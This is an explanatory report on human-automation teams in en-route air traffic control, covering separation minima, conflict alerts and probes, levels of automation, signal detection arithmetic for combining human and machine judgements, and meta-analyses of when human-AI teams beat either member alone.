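# Human-AI teams in air traffic control: when they beat people or automation alone

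## How air traffic is controlled and which parts machines can do

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving. Tower controllers handle runways and taxiways, approach controllers handle the climb and descent around busy airports, and en-route controllers handle the long stretch in between, tracking aircraft mainly by radar. Much of the research on people and automation concerns en-route control, partly because airliners in cruise fly steadily enough for a computer to predict their positions many minutes ahead.

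An en-route controller or small team manages one block of airspace, called a sector. Two aircraft in a sector must usually stay at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so one may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them. This requirement is called the separation minimum. Breaking it is a loss of separation, which is serious but normally still some way from a collision. A conflict is a prediction, which may be wrong, that two aircraft will lose separation unless someone acts.

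### The controller's task

Before a flight enters a sector, controllers in the neighbouring sectors agree where it will cross the boundary and at what level, and the receiving controller accepts it on those terms. While the aircraft is in the sector, the controller looks ahead for conflicts and issues clearances, which are radio instructions to climb, descend, turn or change speed. The controller has to get the aircraft to the level agreed with the next sector before it reaches the far boundary, and then hands it on.

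Two controllers often share a busy sector. In the United States, a radar controller watches the traffic display and talks to the pilots, while a data controller at the next screen plans further ahead, handles flight plans and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. In quieter periods, one person does both jobs.

Good controlling requires more than keeping aircraft above the minimum separation. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course at NATS, the main British air traffic control provider, where instructors grade trainees on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. Under safety, trainees learn to leave the traffic so that every pair of aircraft stays separated even if the controller issues no further instruction. A blocked radio frequency or a moment's distraction then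 does no harm. A trainee who lets two aircraft pass at 5.1 miles and relies on being able to correct them later has kept to the minimum but still controlled badly. Software scored only on losses of separation is therefore held to a lower standard than trainees are.

### One crossing, worked through

Suppose two airliners are cruising at the same level, both at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One flies east and the other north, so their tracks cross at a right angle. The eastbound aircraft is 80 miles from the crossing point and will reach it in 10 minutes. The northbound aircraft is 84 miles away and will arrive 30 seconds later.

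When the eastbound aircraft reaches the crossing, the northbound one is 4 miles away from it. They are closest fifteen seconds later, when the eastbound aircraft is 2 miles past the crossing and the northbound one is 2 miles short of it. The predicted miss distance is therefore √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 miles. Without a clearance, the pair will be in loss of separation, less than 5 miles apart, for about 44 seconds, from 22 seconds before the closest point to 22 seconds after it.

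A level change is the most robust of the controller's three ordinary remedies, because once 1,000 feet separates the two aircraft, their timing at the crossing no longer matters. At a climb rate of 1,000 feet a minute, the manoeuvre takes a minute, and the pilot has to finish it before the gap closes to 5 miles. However, the aircraft may burn more fuel at the new level, or there may be other traffic there.

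A turn has to go the right way. If the northbound aircraft turns left it passes behind the eastbound one and the gap grows. Five degrees to the left, ten minutes out, gives a miss distance of 7.9 miles, whereas five degrees to the right cuts it to 2.2. Slowing the northbound aircraft also lets the other go first, though a cruising jet has little speed to spare. The smallest turn or speed reduction that restores exactly 5 miles depends heavily on when the pilot makes it (the figures treat each change as instantaneous):

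| Time until the eastbound aircraft reaches the crossing | Left turn by the northbound aircraft | Speed reduction by the northbound aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 degrees | 18 knots |
| 5 minutes | 4 degrees | 34 knots |
| 2 minutes | 10 degrees | 76 knots |

Acting early therefore requires only a small manoeuvre, but the early prediction is less certain. If the eastbound aircraft flies just 5 knots slower than forecast over those ten minutes, perhaps because of the wind, the miss distance falls from 2.8 miles to 2.2. The same sort of error can turn a safe pair into a conflict. If the predicted miss distance is 6 miles, a 10-knot shortfall reduces it to 4.7. A controller who waits learns whether the problem is real, but then needs a bigger manoeuvre to fix it. Designers of warning tools face the same trade-off.

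### From the display to automatic action

A machine gives the least help when it only displays the traffic. The screen shows each aircraft's position beside a block of data, usually the callsign, level and speed, and the controller judges the aircraft's paths and spacing by eye.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the two kinds of warning then in use at American en-route centres. Both came from conventional software that projected flight paths forward. Conflict alert extends each aircraft's present speed and heading two to three minutes ahead. If it predicts a loss of separation, the data blocks of both aircraft flash on the radar controller's display. For the crossing pair, that would happen seven or eight minutes into the example, when the remedies are already close to the bottom row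 of the table. Conflict alert doesn't use the flight plan, so it cannot allow for a turn that the pilot is about to make.

Conflict probe also uses the filed flight plan and the cleared route, and looks up to 20 minutes ahead. It comes with trial planning, which lets a controller check a change of route or level for new conflicts before giving it to the pilot. In the setup Rein and colleagues describe, a predicted loss of separation appeared as a red number on the data controller's screen but not on the radar controller's. A controller working alone in heavy traffic, who had the least time to look ahead, was likely to hardly look at that screen. The probe could have been shown on the radar display too, but controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts, and the FAA's researchers worried that it would be distracting.

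With resolution advice, the software also proposes a manoeuvre, such as the left turn above, and the controller accepts, changes or rejects it. *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of such advice in a human-in-the-loop simulation, in which people control simulated traffic in real time. Controllers' everyday tool at the time, the User Request Evaluation Tool, offered a probe and trial planning. Automatic action is the highest level of automation, where the software chooses the manoeuvre and sends it directly to the aircraft.

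That last step can itself be automated to different degrees. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study by an American expert panel, uses a ten-level scale for the automation of decisions. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting, at level 7 it acts and then reports, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the human. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters when the controller is too busy to respond, because the computer then issues the clearance at level 6 but not at level 5.

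### Four stages of automation

A machine can do one part of a job thoroughly and leave another part to people, so a single scale of automation can't describe the whole job. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation.

For the crossing pair, acquiring information means getting the two aircraft's positions, speeds and levels from radar and the flight plans. Analysing it means working out that they will pass 2.8 miles apart. Choosing means deciding to turn the northbound aircraft left rather than have it climb, and acting means transmitting the clearance. Conflict alert and conflict probe automate analysis, resolution advice automates part of the choice, and a system that sends its own clearances automates all four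 stages. The degree of automation is how much of this chain the machine does.

The National Research Council's panel had used a similar scheme two years earlier, with acquisition and analysis merged into one dimension, and added a rule based on risk. Handing an aircraft to the next controller has predictable consequences, so a machine can decide it. The outcome of a clearance is harder to predict because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. For such uncertain and risky tasks, the National Research Council recommended that decision automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option. It also advised that the controller carry out the suggestion by hand or voice, because having to say the clearance encourages the controller to review it first.

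The rule rested on a view of what people do well and badly. The panel judged controllers weak at noticing rare and unexpected events, projecting several flight paths forward in space and time, and holding information in working memory. It rated them highly at solving problems that call for creativity or knowledge from a distant field, provided the information in front of them is accurate and stays visible. On that view, software should project the flight paths and the controller should choose what to do about them. This was expert judgement from 1998 about the software of the time, so whether controllers still choose better than a good algorithm has to be tested by experiment.

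### What is in service in late 2026

The automation now used to separate aircraft is still below the limit that the panel set. Carvell and colleagues write that operational tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest how to resolve the conflicts, and that no system in use automates the controller's decisions. They consider ARGOS, a prototype at Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre, the closest to doing so. Eurocontrol's undated *ARGOS Factsheet* also describes controllers' current aids as limited to detecting conflicts. Airliners carry equipment that issues climb or descend instructions to pilots when a collision may be seconds away, but it is a last resort and not part of the controller's routine work.

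The main candidate for an exception is an American AI-based tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to identify where demand is likely to exceed capacity. SMART began operating around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. On 10 November, the FAA said it was extending the tool to all 22 of its en-route centres (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

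SMART gives advice about the flow of traffic, and that advice passes through several groups of people before anyone acts on it. Pope (2026) reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* that specialists in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the national command center in Virginia. The command center forwards them to the relevant facilities, where local managers decide whether to act. In a one-page summary, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA describes the tool as a planning layer and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The "conflicts" in the summary are largely clashes between plans, such as too many flights for the available capacity, rather than pairs of aircraft about to pass too close.

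The FAA says SMART has helped planners find better routes for 180 flights. On average, each of these flights took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. The figures don't include an estimate of what planners would have achieved without SMART, so they don't show whether planners do better with the software than alone. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked for a pause until the FAA answered questions about safety evaluation and training, but the November announcement did not answer them.

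### Augmentation and complementarity

When people and software share a task, it matters whether the team performs better than the human alone and whether it performs better than the automation alone. Doing better than the human alone is called augmentation, and doing better than both is called complementarity.

Augmentation can occur without complementarity, as an invented example shows. Out of 100 conflicts, a controller working alone spots 80 in time, a probe alone spots 90, and the controller using the probe spots 86. The probe has helped the controller, but the controller has also dismissed some correct warnings, so the team spots fewer conflicts than the probe alone. A full score would also have to count false alerts, which might put the team ahead of the probe.

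The two findings support different decisions. Augmentation is a reason to give controllers the tool, but it leaves open whether the controller adds anything to the tool. An argument that a person should keep the decision because of performance requires complementarity. Other reasons to keep a person in that role include legal responsibility and the need for someone to take over when the software fails.

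Many experiments can only measure augmentation because of how researchers designed them. Rein and colleagues pooled 12 studies of imperfect automation and measured benefit by comparing people who had an aid with people who did not. They modeled their work on an earlier review by Wickens and Dixon (2007), which included only experiments that had an unaided human condition and gave enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which its output is correct. Reliability is not necessarily a score for the machine working alone. If a probe is right 90 percent of the time, that figure measures only detection, because the probe issues no clearances and so cannot keep traffic separated by itself.

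Nobody can test complementarity across the controller's whole job without software that can run a sector by itself. Such software exists in simulators, and Carvell and colleagues have begun testing AI agents on the exercises NATS uses for its trainees.

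## When a team can beat both of its members

A controller working with a conflict probe can do better than either alone only if the two make mistakes on different pairs of aircraft, and if whoever makes the final decision can tell often enough which of them is right. The same arithmetic gives the maximum possible gain for controllers, doctors, baggage screeners and any other imperfect judges. In experiments, people usually achieve little of that gain.

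### Sensitivity

Suppose a controller examines many pairs of aircraft and decides whether each one is a conflict. The hit rate is the share of real conflicts the controller flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless pairs they flag. Neither rate measures skill by itself, since a controller who flagged every pair would have a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, separates skill from readiness to say yes. In the theory, each pair gives the judge a certain strength of evidence, and the judge flags the pair if that strength exceeds a threshold. Conflicts give stronger evidence than harmless pairs on average, but the two ranges overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations of the evidence. It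 follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge who guesses has a d′ of 0.

A controller with a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold midway between the two averages flags 77% of conflicts and 23% of harmless pairs. With a lower threshold, the same controller might flag 90% of conflicts and 41% of harmless pairs, but d′ would still be 1.5. If conflicts and harmless pairs are equally frequent and the threshold is midway (an "unbiased" judge), the share of correct answers is the proportion of the standard normal distribution below d′/2, which is 77% for a d′ of 1.5 and 84% for a d′ of 2.0. In real traffic, harmless pairs far outnumber conflicts, so these percentages are useful only for comparing judges.

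Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the same measure applies to a human, a machine or the two working together. But standard signal detection theory sorts every event into one of two categories, which fits air traffic imperfectly. Two aircraft on course to pass 4.9 miles apart count as a conflict and two on course to pass 5.1 miles apart do not, though the two situations look almost the same on the display.

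### The best possible combination

Take a controller with a d′ of 1.5 and a probe with a d′ of 2.0, and suppose their errors are independent, so that a misleading impression on one side makes a misleading one on the other no more likely. The best team adds up the two sets of evidence, giving each a weight equal to its sensitivity. The averages for conflicts and harmless pairs then lie 1.5 × 1.5 + 2.0 × 2.0 = 6.25 apart, while the combined evidence has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5. Dividing one by the other gives the team a d′ of 2.5. In general, with h for the human and a for the automation:

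d′ = √(d′h² + d′a²)

An unbiased team with a d′ of 2.5 is right about 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the probe alone. Adding the controller, who is clearly the weaker judge here, removes a third of the probe's errors.

Because the formula squares the sensitivities, a much weaker partner adds little. One with half the sensitivity of the better judge can raise the team's d′ by 12%, and one with a tenth of it by half a percent. The exact weights matter less. If the team in the example weighted both sides equally, its d′ would be (1.5 + 2.0)/√2, or 2.47. Equal weights make the team worse than the better judge alone only when the weaker judge has less than about 41% of the better one's sensitivity.

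Independence is a generous assumption. A controller and a probe read the same radar tracks and flight plans, and an unexpected wind like the one in the crossing example could mislead both. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The ideal team then has

d′² = (d′h² + d′a² − 2ρd′h·d′a) / (1 − ρ²)

For the same controller and probe, the formula gives:

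| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Team's d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 84% |

The gain disappears when the correlation between their errors reaches 0.75, the ratio of the two sensitivities (1.5/2.0). At that point the best weight for the controller's evidence is zero, because it adds nothing to the probe's. Above 0.75 the formula shows a gain again, but only because the ideal team would give the controller's evidence a negative weight to cancel the errors both share. A statistician with plenty of data might manage that, but a controller at a screen is unlikely to.

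Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated this correlation from 4,800 images, with varying amounts of visual noise, that both people and image-recognition networks had classified. It was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. When a statistical model combined the answers, a person and a network generally beat two people or two networks, except where the network was too weak. In the example above, a correlation of 0.4 would give the team a d′ of 2.14 and 86% correct, less than half the gain it would get from independent errors. The correlation between a controller and a probe could well be higher because they share so much of their information.

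### When either one can raise the alarm

These formulas assume that the team combines how strong each member's evidence is, but a probe usually gives only an alert or no alert. A simple way to combine yes-or-no judgements is to act if either member flags a pair of aircraft. If the controller and the probe each independently miss 10% of conflicts, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of them. If each also independently raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless pairs, the team raises one on 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% of them.

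The rule therefore cuts misses to a tenth and nearly doubles false alarms. Among 1,000 pairs with 20 real conflicts, it catches an average of 19.8 conflicts, compared with 18 for one judge, but raises about 96 false alarms, compared with 49. Each judge has a d′ of 2.93, and the rule yields 3.62. Ideal weighting would give 4.14 because it uses the strength of each judge's evidence, which a yes or no discards. Correlation reduces the benefit here too, and if the correlation between the two judges' misses is 0.5, both miss 5.5% of conflicts.

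In many control rooms, the operator instead checks only what an alarm has flagged. The team then catches a conflict only if both the alarm and the operator detect it. With the same two judges, that happens for 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of conflicts, fewer than either would catch alone, although false alarms drop to 0.25%.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled such arrangements mathematically, treating the alarm and the operator as two noisy channels with partly correlated errors. Their examples were automated factories, airliner flight decks and power-plant control rooms. Designers usually set an alarm's threshold where the alarm performs best alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is wrong for the team, and that the team could perform much better if designers chose the threshold to suit the operator's workload.

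Given the figures above, if the alarm's threshold is lowered until it catches 98% of conflicts, it will also flag about 19% of harmless pairs. If the operator still judges each alert as accurately as before, the team catches 88% of conflicts and acts on only 1% of harmless pairs. But the operator now has to dismiss almost four times as many false alerts, and an overloaded operator may stop checking them properly.

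### What people do with an aid

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how close people come to the ideal. In three experiments, 113 people recruited at Flinders University in Australia judged whether pictures of random dots, split 52 to 48, were mostly orange or mostly blue. After 100 practice trials, each participant judged 100 pictures alone and 100 after seeing the answer of an aid they knew to be right 93% of the time. The simulated aid drew its evidence at random from a normal curve, with a d′ of 3, so its errors were independent of the participants' errors. Participants learned after every picture whether the answer was correct.

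Averaged over the two colours, participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. That is augmentation. But the aid would have been right 93% of the time without them, and by a rough calculation from the reported sensitivities, an ideal team would have reached about 97%. Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' aided sensitivity with what seven ways of combining the judgements would have produced:

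| Way of combining the two judgements | Participants' d′ compared with it |
|---|---|
| Ideal weighting of both sets of evidence | 1.00 lower |
| Equal weighting of both sets of evidence | 0.92 lower |
| Ideal change of threshold after the aid's yes or no | 0.69 lower |
| Say yes if either one does | 0.46 lower |
| Leave every decision to the better judge | 0.29 lower |
| Side with the aid 93% of the time | 0.11 lower (possibly chance) |
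| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | 0.27 higher |

Participants gave the aid too little influence. Their errors are consistent with needing less evidence to answer "orange" after the aid had answered "orange", but shifting that threshold only about half as far as the aid's record justified. A model in which each person defers to the aid at a fixed rate fitted the data about equally well. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the threshold account because the other model required people's rates of deference to be spread evenly between never and always.

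In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, which could have helped people decide when to defer to it. People who saw this did no better than those who saw only a colour. Adding points for correct answers also made little difference. In a follow-up, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley changed how the aid presented its advice, but this didn't change how people relied on it. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports the same shortfall when people look for a target in luggage rather than judge coloured dots.

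People come closest to ideal use of an aid when the aid is poor. According to *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), participants made almost perfect use of an aid that was barely better than chance, and became less efficient as the aid improved. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis on aids with reliabilities of 60%, 85% and 96%, explains that the right way to treat a useless aid is to ignore it, which people find easy. Better aids still produced better results, but people left more help unused as the aid's reliability increased.

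### Averages over many experiments

Experiments with dot pictures and simulated aids are very different from controlling traffic in a real sector. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed a much wider sample of experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these described 106 experiments with 370 comparisons. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code.

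To put such different scores on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The teams beat people working alone by 0.64, but scored 0.23 worse than whichever member was better alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.07 worse. On average, the teams achieved augmentation but not complementarity (which Vaccaro and colleagues call "synergy"). They found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the 0.64 may be somewhat too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better member. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any single tool.

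The kind of task made a difference. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the team did 0.27 worse than its better member. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the team did 0.19 better, though with only 34 comparisons that gain could be chance. Judging whether two aircraft are in conflict means choosing between fixed options. Composing a sequence of clearances is more open-ended, but unlike an illustration it has right and wrong answers, so the result for creative work may not carry over.

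Whether the human or the AI was better alone mattered more. When the human was better, the team beat both members by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up for several tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73% and the two together scored 69%. People scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI scored 73% and the two together scored 90%.

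Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, give two reasons why a team may fail to beat both members. The information needed for a better answer may not exist, or the person may use it badly. Both problems affected the hotel reviews. If the two judges were unbiased and independent, and real and fake reviews were equally common, the combination formula gives an ideal team accuracy of 73.4%. On that estimate, people could have raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but their involvement lowered it by four points.

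Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it. A simpler reason may be that people give their own judgment too much weight, which does little harm when they are better than the machine but a lot when they are worse. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues examined, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants gave a good aid too little weight. If a person with a d′ of 1 always counts their own evidence double when working with a machine with a d′ of 3, the team's d′ is 2.24, far below the machine's alone. If the two sensitivities are swapped, the team's d′ is 3.13, slightly above the person's alone and close to the ideal of 3.16. If this explanation is right, better software will make it harder for controllers with the final say to add anything, unless they also learn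 to defer to it more often.

### Replies and later analyses

Perhaps the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 studies and found that the typical one was a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 studies included conditions with feedback. In those conditions the team did 0.12 better than its better member, and in the others it did 0.17 worse, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the difference between conditions with and without feedback might be chance.

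The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its answers. Teams given explanations and feedback scored 0.30 above their better member, while those given explanations without feedback scored 0.31 below. One possible reason is that people need to see outcomes before they can tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one. But no study in the set deliberately varied feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Feedback also isn't enough by itself, because Bartlett and McCarley's participants received it on every trial and still performed worse than the aid. Controllers can't get this feedback once they have turned an aircraft away from a predicted conflict, because nobody observes whether the pair would have lost separation.

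Teams using newer AI still do worse, on average, than their better member. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published a successor to the 2024 analysis that covers generative AI, which produces text or images, and uses AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. It covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of them from the earlier set. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but did 0.35 worse than their better member. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced that loss to 0.20. Teams did better where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, a pattern the 2024 analysis could barely examine because only three of its experiments had divided the work in advance. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they excluded rule-based aids, so the analysis does not cover the conflict probes now in service.

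Reviews of medical work have similar findings. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that AI helped clinicians but that the team rarely beat both of its members. Clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output alongside the case than when they saw it after making their own judgment, and junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

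*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) describes an exception, an experiment in which OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o answered 71% of questions correctly, better than the average participant, and people working with it did better still. They seem to have gained by questioning the model and checking its errors. People can do that in a conversation, but a one-word verdict on a dot picture gives them nothing to question.

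Teams also do well when a formula, rather than a person, combines the judgements. Berger and colleagues call complementarity well documented in that case. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone because they made different mistakes. So the information for a better decision often exists, but much of it gets lost when one person has to weigh an aid's advice against their own view in each case.

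### Why the automation-alone score is indispensable

An experiment that only compares people with and without a tool doesn't measure the tool's score alone, which the team also has to beat. In Bartlett and McCarley's data, scores rose from 84% without the aid to 90% with it, but following the aid every time would have given 93%. Without the aid's own score, readers could not have seen this shortfall, however many participants the experiment had. A comparison of people with and without a tool can rule out complementarity if the team does no better than the person alone, but it cannot establish it.

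Steyvers and Kumar observe that a team can easily beat the unaided human when the software is more accurate than the person, since the person could accept every recommendation. Yet only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 meta-analysis included the AI alone. In air traffic control, NASA's comparison of controllers alone, software alone and the two together at resolving conflicts is a rare exception.

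When researchers do test the software alone, they need to choose its settings carefully. By Sorkin and Woods's reasoning, an alarm tuned for a team may flag far more pairs of aircraft than one that has to act on its own alerts. If researchers test the alarm alone at the team's setting, false alarms will lower its score unnecessarily, and the team may appear to beat both members when a retuned alarm would have matched it.

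## Spotting conflicts with an imperfect aid

Conflict probes do better than chance but make mistakes, so an aviation authority deciding whether to put one on a controller's screen wants to know how often it has to be right before it does more good than harm.

In theory, an aid has no minimum reliability, because controllers can ignore a poor one and do as well as before. If they do worse with a poor aid than without it, either they follow it when they shouldn't or its alerts take up time and attention they need for the traffic. The minimum therefore depends on people as well as software, and researchers have to find it by experiment.

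### The 70% threshold

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid with a reliability below 70% is more likely to harm performance than to improve it. They used 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. As Rein and colleagues describe the method, a comparison scored 1 if the aid made performance significantly better, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if the difference could be chance, with a few scores of 2 or −2 for studies that tested several aids. Wickens and Dixon plotted the scores against the aids' reliability and fitted a straight line, which crossed zero at 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

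Scoring results this way discards a lot of information, since a large improvement in a small experiment can score 0 and a trivial one in a large experiment can score 1. When Rein and colleagues redid the analysis for the FAA in 2012, they used Cohen's d, which, like Hedges' g, measures the size of a difference in standard deviations. They also dropped studies that lacked a proper unaided condition or reported too little detail, and added three others. That left 12 studies and 34 comparisons, and the line through them was

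d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

On this line, an aid that is right 65% of the time has no average effect on performance. An aid that is right 75% of the time should improve performance by an average of 0.7 standard deviations, and one that is right 90% of the time by 1.8.

The 65% figure is much less certain than the formula makes it look. Rein and colleagues redrew their sample at random a million times, and the 95% interval for the crossing point ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the effects. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and without them there would be no crossing point. The same research group ran both, using similar simulated flying tasks.

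One of the two, by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, also suggests that a single percentage may not be enough. Students flew a simulated aircraft with aids that were each right 60% of the time. One aid caught every event but raised a false alarm in 80% of the cases where nothing was wrong, and performance fell more than two standard deviations below the unaided level. Another raised no false alarms but missed 80% of the events. With that aid, one measure of performance fell by a standard deviation and another rose slightly. False alarms apparently did more damage than misses here, though across all 12 studies Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between either kind of error and the benefit of an aid.

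Most participants in the 12 studies were not experts at the task. The largest benefits, around six standard deviations, came from students doing an artificial visual search. Rein and colleagues warn that experienced controllers perform much better unaided, so an aid that is right 80% or even 90% of the time might make their performance worse.

Still, controllers' unaided judgement is imperfect. *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging Objects* describes earlier experiments in which students, trainee controllers and licensed controllers judged whether pairs of aircraft would conflict. Participants often saw a conflict where there was none, especially when the aircraft converged at a narrow angle. At such angles, a small error in estimating a position can greatly change the predicted paths. For a pair like that, a probe that correctly gives no alert could prevent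 an unnecessary clearance.

### Counting correct silences

Reliability gives an aid credit for every correct answer, including each harmless pair for which it correctly gives no alert. In air traffic nearly all pairs are harmless. Take 1,000 pairs of aircraft, 10 of them real conflicts, and a probe that flags 95% of the conflicts and 5% of the harmless pairs. On average it will produce these results:

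| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real conflicts | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 990 harmless pairs | 49.5 | 940.5 |

The probe classifies 950 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, so its reliability is 95%. But only 10 or so of the roughly 59 alerts the controller sees are true, so the probe seems wrong five times out of six to someone who notices only the alerts.

A probe that never gave an alert would classify 990 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, making it 99% reliable, but it would miss every conflict. For half of the alerts to be true, designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 1% without losing any real conflicts.

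Reliability also depends on which harmless pairs are counted, even when the probe's alerts stay the same. A controller can see without software that two aircraft 200 miles apart are safe, so an analyst might count only the harmless pairs that a controller could have wondered about. If there are 200 such pairs, including all those that the probe wrongly flagged, reliability falls to 76%. With 100 such pairs it is 55%, and without counting any of the pairs that the probe correctly left unflagged it is 16%.

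Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with the FAA's own probe, which was conventional, rule-based software. FAA engineers had tested it on recorded traffic from the Washington en-route centre. Real recordings contain few conflicts because controllers have already resolved them, so the engineers shifted flights in time to create more. They then counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically of each other, about 17,000 pairs in all. An alert that came too late counted as a miss. The best results on each measure, before and after the engineers adjusted the software, were:

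| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts flagged in time | 92% | 91% |
| Harmless pairs flagged | 8% | 4% |
| Alerts that were true | 11% | 20% |
| Reliability, counting correct silences | 92% | 96% |
| Reliability, giving no credit for them | 10% | 19% |

The probe's reliability was far above the required 65% when calculated the first way, but far below it, and below the bottom of the confidence interval, when calculated the second way. Tests with Chicago traffic gave similar results, with 95% by the first method and 24% by the second. The Washington figures imply that only about one pair in 100 was a real conflict, as in the example above.

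Neither figure can show whether the probe would help. The first counts the probe's silence as correct even for pairs 24 miles and 3,000 feet apart, which would hardly ever concern a controller. The second leaves out all correct silences, including those for two aircraft that will pass at 7 miles, where a controller might well have hesitated. The 65% threshold mixes the two methods, because some of the 12 studies recorded no correct silences, while in others they made up as much as 95% of all events. Rein and colleagues concluded that a correct answer should raise the score only to the extent that it gives the controller useful information, and that controllers would have to help decide which pairs qualify.

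The engineers' changes cut the number of false alerts for each true one from about nine to four. Controllers would probably notice that improvement more than the rise in reliability from 92% to 96%. Nuisance alerts are also a problem with the last-minute warnings in live facilities.

### Experiments with controllers

The only air traffic control study among the 12 was by Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), who tested certified controllers with imperfect aids. One aid was right 67% of the time, and its only errors were missed conflicts. Controllers performed about as well with it as without an aid (d = 0.07). Another aid was right 75% of the time, and its only errors were false alarms. It improved performance by 0.49 standard deviations. The line that Rein and colleagues fitted to all 12 studies predicts gains of 0.12 and 0.69, so the controllers gained slightly less than predicted with each aid.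 The aids differed in both accuracy and type of error, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The effect sizes measure only augmentation, which is the improvement over controllers working without an aid.

An average benefit can hide what happens when the aid is wrong. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a conflict detection aid in a simulation of Free Flight. Under this proposal, pilots would choose their own headings, levels and speeds and keep themselves separated, and controllers would intervene only if the spacing fell below a set value. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. In a second experiment, with an imperfect aid, controllers were worse at detecting one particular conflict than without it.

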